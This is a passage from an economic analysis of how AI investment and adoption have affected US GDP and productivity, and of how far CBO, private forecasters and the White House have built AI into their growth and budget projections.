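| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if spending levels off | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if spending keeps rising | +0.7 | −0.35 |

*The third row assumes that spending above trend stays at 1.6 percent of GDP. The last row adds half a percent of GDP a year.*

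Companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them. This is 2.5 percent of GDP, which is 1.3 percentage points above the earlier trend. About three quarters of the extra spending goes to foreign suppliers, and American producers receive the rest, about 0.3 percent of GDP. The total effect in the model is also 0.3 percent of GDP, so the added spending by people who earn money from the boom roughly offsets the investment that higher interest rates discourage.

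The effect on growth is smaller than the headlines suggested. The surge began in mid-2024, so a 0.6 percent gain by the third quarter of 2026 amounts to about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. If companies hold spending at its current record rate, its contribution to growth will soon fall to almost nothing.

The stock market accounts for about half of the 0.6 percent, because people whose shares have risen spend more. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since the release of ChatGPT. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, Bivens roughly estimates an effect of similar size. If share prices fell from 40 to 30 times earnings, households would lose $10 trillion. If they cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, spending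 would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65 percent of GDP. AI-related shares account for 50 to 60 percent of the market's rise since 2022. If they accounted for the same proportion of the fall, their part of the spending cut would be 0.3 to 0.4 percent of GDP.

This spending could also disappear quickly. If the building boom ended and the AI stock gains vanished, the model implies that growth would be about half a point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. But FRB/US may understate effects in both directions. In *What If?*, a collection of such simulations, Furman notes that the model tends to respond weakly to any shock, partly because economists estimated it on data from calm periods. It also handles supply chains and the financial system poorly.

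A broader definition of AI spending gives a larger estimate, even for an earlier point in the boom. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimate that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was already about 0.5 percent larger than it would have been on the 2011–2022 trend. Their definition covers software, power construction, and research and development as well as data centres, so it includes some spending that has little to do with AI.

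### What the spending would otherwise have financed

American firms had little spare capacity when the boom began. Furman describes an economy that the Federal Reserve considered fully employed, with inflation above its target. Extra demand in such an economy mostly raises prices or displaces other spending. In his simulation that includes the stock market, the Federal Reserve's interest rate is about 0.35 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, which makes mortgages and business loans more expensive.

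Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on factory construction fell by 22 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13 percent each. The main exception was spending on power plants and other energy projects, which rose by 6 percent, some of it probably to supply data centres.

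The decline of 0.7 percent of GDP is about half as large as the rise in data centre spending, but AI did not cause all of the decline. Factory construction was already falling after a boom that federal subsidies had encouraged, and many companies need less office space since their staff began working from home. Some of the displaced spending was also on foreign goods. The overall trade balance has hardly changed, because imports for data centres surged while the rest of the trade deficit shrank.

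American suppliers have added little capacity. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that almost all the new manufacturing capacity is in the industries that make computers, communications equipment and chips, which produce about 3 percent of manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level. Where the build-out has strained domestic suppliers, it has mostly raised prices and imports. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that memory chip and software prices have risen enough to raise overall inflation.

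AI companies may displace more investment from now on because they increasingly need outside funding. A company that builds from its own profits gives up dividends, share buybacks or other projects, while one that borrows competes directly with home buyers, manufacturers and governments for credit. Van Nieuwerburgh puts capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. He estimates that the whole build-out would take an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than America's canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications networks took in their booms.

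### Productivity since 2022

Furman's simulations leave out any increase in what workers and machines can produce. Arguments for such an increase usually start with the rise in US labour productivity growth, which according to CSIS went from about 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4 percent a year since 2022.

Chance could explain much of the 1.1-point pickup in growth, and the underlying trend may not have changed. Forecasters usually assume that noise in annual growth figures has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which gives a four-year average a standard error of 0.75 points. The pickup is about one and a half standard errors, or fewer if the old trend is uncertain.

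The latest productivity figures are good, but they do not show whether AI is the cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of 2.1 percent growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4 percent in December. It also raised annualised growth for the quarter from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020, because output was higher than first estimated. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, which is faster than the 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

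Productivity growth has also not accelerated as AI has spread. Few firms used generative AI in 2023, and many more do now, so its contribution should have grown each year. Yet productivity growth over the past year equals the average since 2022. If AI now explains a large part of the pickup, some other cause must have explained most of it at first and then faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew.

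### The case for labour hoarding

Philip Luck, who wrote the CSIS study, thinks the productivity gains come mostly from a delayed adjustment in the labour market. During the pandemic, many firms expected demand to rebound and kept more staff than they needed, a practice economists call labour hoarding. When demand was slow to return, they stopped hiring or let people go.

A company with 100 employees may need only 95. If five leave and nobody replaces them, output stays the same and output per worker rises by about 5 percent. The company gets this gain without adopting new technology, and can't repeat it once the surplus staff are gone.

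In Luck's growth accounting, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed. With labour's share at two thirds, that slowdown alone adds about 0.9 points a year to measured TFP growth, which Luck calculates is slightly more than the entire pickup. Capital input also grew more slowly, which he finds hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology unless the statistics omit a great deal of intangible capital.

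This calculation traces the productivity gain to a slowdown in hours but doesn't show why hours slowed. If a company replaced five employees with AI and kept its output constant, the accounts would look the same as if it had let go five idle employees. Luck needs other evidence to attribute the slowdown to labor hoarding.

Luck first compares the years since 2022 with earlier periods. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its norm of 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. Productivity also jumped after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, but mainly because firms cut hours faster than output fell or recovered. Luck finds that the years since 2022 look like the period after 2009. They don't resemble the early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, when output grew by about 3 percent a year, productivity grew by 1.5 percent, and hours were still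 rising.

The labour force was growing by 1.4 percent a year in the 1990s and is barely growing now, so the comparison with that decade is less informative than it looks. With so few new workers, the economy can't match the output growth of the late 1990s even if technology improves just as fast. In the newest data, hours in nonfarm business were roughly flat, rising by 0.2 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, although Luck describes them as falling. Fewer immigrants and an older population would have slowed growth in hours even without labour hoarding or AI.

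Luck's best evidence is a comparison across industries. If AI had raised productivity nationally, the industries most exposed to it should show the largest gains. He tested six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted where growth in hours worked slowed after 2022 or where productivity growth picked up through 2024.

He then replaced AI exposure with a measure of labor hoarding, meaning how many extra workers each industry had kept through 2021. Growth in hours slowed more in industries that had hoarded more labor, and the relationship was statistically significant. When he put hoarding and each AI measure into the same regression, hoarding still predicted the slowdown and AI exposure still did not.

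These results make it unlikely that AI caused most of the early pickup, but they provide little evidence about a smaller effect. The productivity comparison ends in 2024 because statisticians had not published later industry data. Korinek and colleagues' estimate of how much work people do with AI implies a gain in national TFP of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, and the gain must have been smaller in 2024. Ordinary year-to-year changes in productivity would have hidden it even in industries that used AI several times as much as average. Luck's regressions could detect an effect large enough to change the productivity of whole industries, but few of the task-based estimates would have predicted one that large so early.

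Luck's budget warning depends on how much of the pickup forecasters have built into their projections. If productivity growth falls 0.1 points short of the forecast, federal borrowing rises by roughly $300 billion over ten years. Luck puts the extra borrowing at about $1.1 trillion if half of the gain from slower growth in hours reverses, and at $2.2 trillion if all of it does. The larger figure corresponds to about 0.7 points of annual growth. But CBO expects output per labour force member to grow by only 1.4 to 1.6 percent a year, so it can't have extended the whole pickup into its forecast. Removing 0.7 points would leave productivity growing about as slowly as in the 1970s.

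### Capital and utilisation

Firms can also raise output per hour by working their staff and machines harder. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version of TFP that removes this effect. It estimates the effect largely from changes in how long people work. CSIS reports that this adjusted TFP grew by 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. On this measure, almost none of that year's productivity growth came from better technology or organisation.

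One year is short for such a volatile series, and the longer record is somewhat better. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) gives the San Francisco Fed's September figures for early 2023 to the second quarter of 2026.

| Business sector, percent a year | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |
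| From capital and utilisation | *0.7* | 1.3 | *+0.6* |
| From everything else | *0.8* | *1.2* | *+0.4* |

*Figures in italics are approximate. They rely on the statement that the contribution of capital and utilisation nearly doubled.*

The last row includes both TFP and changes in the skills and experience of the workforce. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) separates the two. Comparing the 2010s with the period since 2023, he finds that improvements in skills and experience added about 0.2 points a year to the pickup, while TFP growth improved only modestly. If the same 0.2 points applied to the San Francisco Fed's figures, about 0.2 points would be left for TFP from all causes, including AI.

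Sytsma finds the largest increase in capital deepening, whose contribution rose from 0.3 to 0.9 points a year. This seems to contradict Luck, who finds that capital grew more slowly than before. Most of the conflict disappears because capital deepening measures growth in capital per hour worked, which also rises when hours grow more slowly. If growth in hours slows by 1.3 points and growth in capital does not change, capital deepening adds about 0.4 points more to productivity growth, given capital's one-third share. Much of the apparent investment effect may therefore reflect slower hiring instead of new data centres. Different periods and data could explain the rest of the conflict.

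Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, also found no TFP gain behind the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026). When he added the first data for 2026, TFP growth turned negative.

All these calculations can understate TFP during an investment boom, because growth accounting credits new equipment with the return investors normally need, even if it doesn't earn that return yet. Servers, for example, become obsolete within a few years, so they may have to earn 40 percent of their cost each year. If companies install servers worth 1 percent of GDP, the accounts would then credit them with 0.4 percent of GDP. If half of those servers still lack power or customers, measured TFP is 0.2 percent too low. Weak TFP in 2025 and 2026 could partly reflect data centres that have not yet reached full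 use.

### Evidence that AI has raised productivity

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) report in a Kansas City Fed bulletin, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, that industries with higher AI adoption have had faster productivity growth. But adoption explains little of the change in how much each industry contributes to national productivity growth, and a small group of industries produced most of the gains.

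The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effect indirectly from data on what industries buy and produce. In the baseline model, AI appears to raise productivity and let industries use fewer inputs. It is also associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. The paper presents a second model as a caution against relying on the first.

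These findings differ from Luck's partly because he measured exposure to AI, while the Kansas City Fed measured how many firms had adopted it. Adoption is more relevant because unused software can't raise productivity. But measuring adoption makes cause and effect harder to separate, since well-managed industries that were already growing quickly may have adopted AI first.

The clearest gains are in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications, film and online services. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. AI may be the reason, since programmers were among the first to use it heavily. But software companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, and several have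 since laid staff off, which could also raise productivity. One executive whose company had blamed AI for layoffs told Mihov that the company had in fact hired too many people. Even a large gain in this sector would have a limited effect on the whole economy, because the sector produces only about a twentieth of GDP. If its productivity grew 5 percentage points a year faster than before, national productivity growth would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

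AI could also be contributing more than the statistics show if many firms are still in the early dip of the productivity J-curve. Furman sorts firms into three groups: those that have assigned people to work on AI but don't yet produce more, a majority that hardly use it, and perhaps 10 percent that have learned to use it well and gained a lot. If he is right, losses in the first group offset some of the third group's gains in the statistics.

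Revised data might also show more growth, as they eventually did for 1996. In the newest release, productivity at nonfinancial corporations, whose output statisticians estimate from incomes, rose by 5.0 percent over the past year, twice as fast as in nonfarm business. The gap could mean that the spending figures used for nonfarm business are missing output, or that the income figures are too high. Past revisions have gone both up and down, so a forecaster should not count on an upward one.

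Carollo and colleagues found that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Unmeasured investment and revisions can't easily reconcile this timing with AI being the main cause. However, they finished most of their analysis in June 2026 and could not consider the strong third quarter.

According to Yicai, Furman estimates that AI has added a total of about 0.5 percent to US productivity since 2019. On the data he had in July, productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year over that period, which left it about 4 percent higher than growth of 1.5 percent a year would have. By his estimate, AI accounted for about an eighth of that difference. Almost all of AI's contribution must have come after 2022, so it amounts to roughly 0.15 points a year since then. The task-based estimate from Korinek and colleagues implies about 0.1 points a year of TFP over the same years. The two figures rest on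 judgement as much as data, but they are of the same order of magnitude, and both are far too small to explain a pickup of 1.1 points.

### The forecast from January 2020

A forecast made before generative AI can also give a rough estimate of how GDP would have grown without it. In January 2020, CBO expected GDP to grow by 2.2 percent that year and by an average of 1.7 percent a year over the following decade. At those rates, GDP would have grown by about 11 percent between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025. It grew by nearly 15 percent, despite a pandemic that CBO had not foreseen, and ended 2025 about 3 percent above the forecast.

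At the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, GDP was close to the level CBO had projected, and almost all of the excess appeared in the next three years. This timing is consistent with an effect from AI, but the excess includes the effects of everything CBO did not anticipate. Adding Furman's 0.5 percent for productivity to his 0.6 percent for spending gives 1.1 percent. This is a generous estimate of AI's contribution, since both figures apply to 2026 and the spending effect was smaller in 2025, but it still leaves about two thirds of the excess to other causes.

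Immigration, which rose far above official projections in the years to 2024, also contributed to recent growth. Federal Reserve staff estimate that the potential labour force grew by 1.1 percent in 2024, while CBO had typically assumed about 0.4 percent. With labour's share of income at two thirds, that difference would raise GDP by about half a percent in a single year. Immigration directly raises total hours worked but has a much weaker effect on output per hour, so it helps explain GDP growth more than productivity growth.

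Fiscal policy raised demand. When CBO made its forecast, it knew about the 2017 tax cuts but not the pandemic relief laws or the 2025 tax and spending law. In Furman's simulations, removing the 2021 American Rescue Plan raises unemployment by up to 0.9 percentage points. Such effects normally fade within a few years, so the plan is a better explanation for the fast recovery in 2021 than for the growth of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 law affects the end of the period and 2026.

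Tariffs may also have briefly raised GDP. In Furman's simulation, the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 raise GDP by up to 0.3 percent in mid-2026, because buyers switch from imports to American goods. That is about as large as the effect of the data centres alone. But the simulation leaves out retaliation and business uncertainty, which could reverse the result. In most versions of the model, a lasting 10 percent tariff lowers GDP by about 0.3 percent after ten years, because companies pay more for foreign equipment and invest less.

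Remote work may have raised productivity by saving office space and letting companies hire from a wider area, though it can also make training and teamwork harder. New businesses may also have contributed. Applications to start one jumped in 2020 and stayed high for years, and young companies are often quicker than old ones to try new methods. Both changes began before ChatGPT was released. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much either added to national productivity, so forecasters can't isolate AI's effect by subtracting the known causes.

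### Observations that would separate the causes

The causes should leave different traces in the data.

| Cause | When it should raise growth | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI, through productivity | From 2023, and more each year | Heavy users gain most, and keep their gains when hiring recovers |
| AI, through spending | From mid-2024 until spending levels off | Imports, interest rates and equipment prices rise |
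| End of labour hoarding | For a few years after 2022 | Firms that kept the most surplus staff gain most, and then the gains stop |
| Immigration | Until 2024, with a reversal afterwards | Hours rise more than output per hour |
| Fiscal policy | 2020–2021, and again in 2026 | Unemployment falls and inflation rises, then both effects fade |
| Tariffs | Briefly from 2025, with losses later | Imports fall and prices rise |
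| Remote work | Mostly in the first years after 2020 | Gains appear in jobs that people can do from home |
| New firms | Gradually after 2020 | Young firms account for the gains |

Immigration has already become easier to rule out as a cause of recent growth. Federal Reserve staff estimate that potential labour force growth falls almost to zero in 2026, yet output per hour has kept rising at about the same rate as before. A growing supply of workers therefore can't explain this year's fast productivity growth.

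Remote work is harder to distinguish from AI because the same office jobs are the most exposed to both. A regression of productivity on AI exposure could therefore measure the effect of working from home instead. Timing would help separate the two, because an industry that moved to remote work in 2020 should have made most of its gains from the move before 2023, while gains from AI should appear only after its firms began to use the technology seriously. New firms pose a different problem, since some of them exist only because AI let a few people do work that once required a large staff. Counting these firms as a separate cause of growth would understate AI's effect.

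Prices can help separate AI's effect on GDP through spending from its effect through productivity. If AI makes services cheaper to produce, competition should eventually slow price increases for legal research, customer support and software. So far, Carollo and colleagues find higher prices for software and memory chips, which fits a spending boom better than a productivity boom. However, some of the rise in software prices may reflect new AI features that statisticians have not fully counted as quality improvements.

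The fall in labour's share of income is harder to interpret. Workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. AI that replaces workers would lower the share, as it does in Anthropic's scenarios. But the share also falls whenever productivity grows faster than pay, which can happen when firms shed surplus staff.

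Industry data for 2025 and 2026 will be the first to cover years in which many firms used AI for more than a few tasks. If Luck's six exposure measures still predict nothing in those years, even a moderate AI effect will be hard to defend. If exposed industries have outperformed others and labour hoarding no longer predicts anything, the case for AI will be much stronger than it is now. Renewed hiring will provide another test, because it should end the gains from using up surplus staff but not those from AI. But the labour force is hardly growing, so it may take years for hours worked to rise enough to show the difference.

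## How far official and professional forecasts have been raised for AI

Budget agencies have to publish forecasts long before anyone knows for certain what caused recent growth. In December 2024, CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* described the size, timing and even direction of AI's effects on federal revenue and spending as uncertain. By February 2026, CBO's forecast included an extra 0.1 percentage points a year of productivity growth from AI between 2026 and 2036, according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

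After ten years, that adds up to about 1 percent of GDP. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, also reports CBO's projection that output in 2036 will be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI. CBO's deficit projections imply a GDP of about $46 trillion that year, so the gain is roughly $460 billion.

CBO's adjustment is close to Acemoglu's estimate, which works out to about 0.1 points of GDP growth a year. Penn Wharton expects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, and the task-based calculation with newer evidence gave 0.25 to 0.7 points a year. But CBO adds its 0.1 points to a 25-year average, and using that average already means assuming a steady supply of new technology. A forecaster who expects AI to partly replace fading sources of growth could accept a larger estimate of AI's contribution and still add no more than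 CBO did.

### Why CBO's growth forecast barely moved

In January 2026, CBO listed the adoption of generative AI among the forces supporting growth early in its forecast, in 2027 and 2028. It expected slower labour force growth and the fading boost to demand from the 2025 tax and spending law to hold growth back, and projected growth of 1.8 percent in those two years.

CBO (2026) says its growth projections for the years after 2026 are also generally the same as those of January 2025, because some factors raised them and others lowered them.

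Lower immigration alone could have cancelled most of the 1 percent gain in GDP from AI. According to Bove, CBO now expects 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035 than it did a year earlier. If between three quarters and all of them would have worked, the US labour force of roughly 170 million would be 1.1 to 1.4 percent smaller. With labour's share of income at two thirds, GDP would be about 0.7 to 0.9 percent lower.

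CBO estimates that the administration's actions on immigration add $0.5 trillion to deficits over ten years. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth reduces those deficits by about $0.3 trillion. By these figures, AI more than makes up for the lost output but offsets only about 60 percent of the increase in deficits.

CBO lists AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast, according to Bove. It sees a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 2.4 percentage points wide, 24 times the size of CBO's adjustment for AI.

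CBO's next growth forecast will probably be higher. Its director, Phillip Swagel, said at a Minneapolis Fed conference in October 2026 that the agency had detected an increase in total factor productivity growth. He said the forecast due in early 2027 would incorporate CBO's views on AI and show stronger growth, but he did not say by how much (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

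### The Survey of Professional Forecasters since 2023

Private forecasters have raised their productivity growth forecasts by more than CBO's AI adjustment, though not necessarily because of AI. Kishor reports that the median SPF forecast for annual productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3 percent in early 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026. An extra half point a year would raise output per hour by about 5 percent after ten years.

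Forecasters cut their estimate to 1.3 percent in February 2023, in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT. They had little time to judge the technology, and productivity had fallen in 2022. Kishor notes that the first increase came a year later. But the survey asks this question only once a year, so a forecaster who changed her mind about AI in the spring of 2023 could not report it until February 2024.

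Forecasters could have made most of the increase just by responding to recent productivity data, without any view on AI. Productivity has grown by about 2.4 percent a year since 2022. A forecaster who started at 1.3 percent, and each year treated 11.5 percent of the gap between actual growth and the forecast as a change in trend, would have reached 1.64 percent after three such years. That rise is two thirds of the actual increase. The remaining 0.16 points could reflect optimism about AI, a greater willingness to believe recent data, or a change in who answered the survey.

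Forecasts of GDP growth have stayed lower than the productivity forecasts might suggest. In October 2025, the average forecast in Blue Chip Economic Indicators, which surveys more than 40 private forecasters, was 1.9 percent a year for the early 2030s, according to the White House (2026). The Survey of Professional Forecasters' 1.8 percent forecast for productivity growth is compatible with this if its forecasters mean productivity in nonfarm business. Subtracting half a point to convert that to the whole economy leaves 1.3 percent, and adding labour growth of about half a percent gives roughly the Blue Chip figure.

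### What higher productivity should do to interest rates

The SPF's forecasters also expect higher real interest rates. Kishor subtracts their ten-year inflation forecast from their forecast for ten-year government bond yields and finds that the implied real rate rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 percent over the same three years.

Growth theory predicts a rise, both because investment pays better and because people who expect higher incomes save less now. In the standard textbook model, the long-run relationship is:

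real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption per person

Impatience is the return people require to put off spending, and γ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises over time. If γ is between 1 and 2, as economists often assume, half a point of extra growth should raise the real rate by 0.5 to 1.0 points. The SPF's increase of 0.7 points falls within that range.

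However, government borrowing may explain part of the increase. Swagel estimates that each percentage point added to the ratio of federal debt to GDP raises long-term interest rates by 0.015 points. CBO expects that ratio to rise from 101 percent in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036, which would add almost 0.3 points to long-term rates. CBO gives both higher debt and faster productivity growth as reasons it expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade.

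By contrast, Kevin Warsh and the Trump administration had argued that AI's productivity gains would allow lower interest rates, Lawder and Cowan reported when Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, was still the nominee. Faster productivity growth can reduce inflation by lowering the labour cost of each unit of output. A central bank could then keep its policy rate lower for a while, even if the real rate that balances saving and investment had risen.

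The SPF's forecasters seem to expect little of this effect. Their long-run inflation forecast has stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 percent since the mid-1990s, while their productivity forecast has ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 percent. Kishor finds a correlation of only −0.19 between the two, probably because forecasters trust the Federal Reserve to hit its inflation target whatever happens to productivity.

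### The Federal Reserve, the IMF, the OECD and the White House

Federal Reserve policymakers appear to have raised their view of long-run growth. Their median projection was 1.8 percent in September 2025, and by May 2026 they expected 2 percent, according to CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. The published median is not broken down by cause, so nobody can tell how much of the increase reflects AI. If the labour force grows by 0.4 percent a year, as CBO projects, GDP growth of 2 percent would require productivity growth of about 1.6 percent, slightly more than CBO expects in the early 2030s. The Federal Reserve's own staff had found only small effects of AI on productivity so far, according to Carollo and colleagues.

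In its annual review of the US economy, the IMF (2026) says productivity growth has been strong and broad-based for several years. It expects GDP to grow slightly faster in 2026 than in 2025 because of expansionary fiscal policy, a fading drag from tariffs and the interest rate cuts of 2025, and does not list AI as a reason.

The OECD uses scenarios for slow, medium and fast AI adoption. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes a chart in the OECD's *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026* that gives AI's yearly contribution to productivity in seven rich economies over the next decade under each scenario. Scenarios let forecasters publish a high estimate without adopting it as their main forecast, but a finance ministry still has to choose one figure for its budget. In separate work on recent productivity data, the OECD says that the figures "may partly reflect emerging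 AI effects".

The White House forecasts much faster growth than the others. It expects 3.5 percent in 2026, 3.1 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, and about 2.9 percent after that. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) predicts that generative AI will begin "a new wave of profound economic transformation". American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* notes that the administration relies on AI to raise TFP without giving a figure for TFP growth. Without that figure, outsiders cannot check whether the contribution it expects from AI is reasonable.

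| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast | How AI enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | GDP 1.8 (January 2025) | GDP 1.8 (February 2026) | In the baseline, about 0.1 points a year |
| SPF | Productivity 1.3 (early 2023) | Productivity 1.8 (early 2026) | Each forecaster decides |
| Blue Chip | | GDP 1.9 (October 2025) | No separate figure |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | GDP 1.8 (September 2025) | GDP 2.0 (by May 2026) | No separate figure |
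| IMF | | 2026 only | Not among its reasons for faster growth |
| OECD | | | In scenarios |
| White House | GDP 4, then 2 from 2029 | GDP 3.0 (April 2026) | In the baseline, no separate figure |

*Long-run growth, percent a year.*

According to CRFB, the White House's earlier forecast had growth of roughly 4 percent a year from 2025 to 2028 and 2 percent afterwards. That was close to a level effect, in which growth rises temporarily and then returns to normal. The new forecast starts lower but stays above 2 percent throughout the budget window.

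Part of the gap with CBO comes from different rules. The White House assumes that Congress and the agencies will carry out its policies, while CBO assumes that current law stays in place. The White House also finished its forecast in early November 2025, before any of the events of 2026. The September update, the Office of Management and Budget's *Mid-Session Review* (2026), has three pages of text and tables and no new growth forecast. Econbrowser's *The Blackest Black Box Mid-Session Review Ever* concludes that the November forecast presumably still stands.

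Interest rates are the weakest part of the White House forecast. It has ten-year bond yields falling to 3.3 percent with inflation at 2.2 percent, a real rate of 1.1 percent. CBO expects much slower growth but a nominal yield of about 4.3 percent and a real rate of about 2 percent. In theory, faster growth should raise real rates, so the White House should have the higher rate. Lower government borrowing could narrow the gap of about 0.9 points, but by Swagel's estimate the debt ratio would have to be 60 percentage points lower to reduce rates by that much.

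### Whether the adjustment should be larger

Jason Furman, the economist who simulated the effects of the data centre boom, expects considerably more from AI than CBO does. He told Yicai that his preferred forecast was for US labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, but that he did not expect the 10 percent growth that some people in Silicon Valley do. If productivity growth rose by that much in nonfarm business, which is about three quarters of GDP, GDP growth would rise by 0.75 percentage points, and after ten years GDP would be almost 8 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

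He argues that wider adoption could keep raising productivity even if the models stopped improving, because firms use only a small part of what existing models can do. Companies now losing time while they learn to use AI should eventually gain from it, and those that have barely started will follow.

There is also a statistical reason to add more than 0.1 points. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which can be well below the average when a few outcomes are very large. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of adding 0.1 points to growth and a 20 percent chance of adding a full point. The middle outcome is 0.1 points, but the average is 0.28. A government that wants its budget errors to cancel out over many years should plan on the average. These probabilities are illustrative, and a forecaster would also have to include the chance that AI disrupts the economy and lowers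 growth.

Others are more cautious. Philip Luck of CSIS and Ilian Mihov of INSEAD both found that the recent productivity growth did not come from technology, and Mihov told Yicai that it was too optimistic to rely on an "AI miracle" to justify lower interest rates.

Their evidence is stronger against extrapolating recent growth than against adjusting for AI. The two are easy to confuse because both raise the forecast. If the past three years of fast growth came only from firms using up surplus staff, forecasters should ignore that growth, but AI could still add to productivity in the 2030s as more firms adopt it. CBO added its 0.1 points because it expects this later adoption, and Luck's industry data, which end in 2024, can hardly be used to test that expectation.

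Forecasters could count AI twice, however. Any AI gains in recent TFP data raise CBO's 25-year average, and CBO then adds a separate adjustment for AI. The overlap must be small for now. If AI had raised TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points in each of the past three years, an equally weighted average would have risen by only about 0.01 points. The overlap would matter more after ten years of strong growth from AI. CBO would then have to shrink or drop the adjustment, as it dropped its special adjustment for computers in 2005.

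Forecasters raised their projections too late in 2000 and 2001, and by too much just before growth weakened, so the episode doesn't clearly support either side. A small, explicit adjustment that CBO can revise each year has an advantage over changing the whole trend, because readers can see how much of the forecast depends on AI.

### What a forecast error costs

CBO publishes rules of thumb for how its budget projections would change if the economy differed from its forecast. In one scenario, as CBO (2024) defined it, productivity grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly every year than forecast. In *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), CBO estimates that its four scenarios, which also cover other economic conditions, would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over ten years. CSIS puts the increase from slower productivity growth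 at about $300 billion.

If AI adds nothing, deficits would be about $300 billion larger than CBO projects, or 1.2 percent of the $24.4 trillion total. If it adds 0.5 percentage points a year instead of 0.1, they would be about $1.2 trillion smaller. The rule is meant for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the changes get larger.

The White House publishes a similar calculation for a full percentage point of slower growth in every year, with no change in unemployment.

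| $ billion | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 | Total, 2026–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 24 | 140 | 284 | 453 | 650 | 880 | 4,367 |
| Change in spending | 0 | +3 | +7 | +4 | −12 | −46 | −59 |
| Increase in the deficit | 24 | 143 | 291 | 457 | 639 | 834 | 4,308 |

*Fiscal years. The total includes the years not shown.*

The cost in 2036 is about 35 times the cost in 2026, so a forecasting error about AI does little harm to a budget if it lasts only a year or two, but costs trillions over a decade. The White House's total of $4.31 trillion for one percentage point works out to $431 billion for 0.1 points, compared with $300 billion under CBO's rule. About half of that difference arises because the White House's calculation covers eleven years instead of ten.

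The gap between CBO's and the administration's growth forecasts is twelve times the size of CBO's AI adjustment. When CBO evaluated the President's budget with its own assumptions, it projected $7.8 trillion less revenue than the administration did, which American Action Forum attributes to the difference in growth. According to the White House's table, growth 1.2 points slower would reduce revenue by about $5.2 trillion. Other assumptions, such as how much of national income is taxable, probably account for much of the rest.

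The choice of forecast also determines whether federal debt is projected to rise or fall as a share of GDP over the next decade. CBO projects that it will rise to 120 percent of GDP by 2036 under current law. CRFB calculates in *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget* that debt under the administration's equivalent baseline would peak at 102 percent by 2029 and fall to 95 percent by 2036.

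### How fast the economy would have to grow

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that with 3 percent growth "we grow our way out of this". Swagel roughly estimates that real growth would have to reach 5 to 6 percent to stop debt from rising as a share of GDP. Ma says Penn Wharton's figure is 3.5 to 4 percent, averaged over a decade.

A simple formula explains much of the disagreement. Debt stays constant as a share of GDP when:

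nominal GDP growth = interest rate + primary deficit ÷ debt

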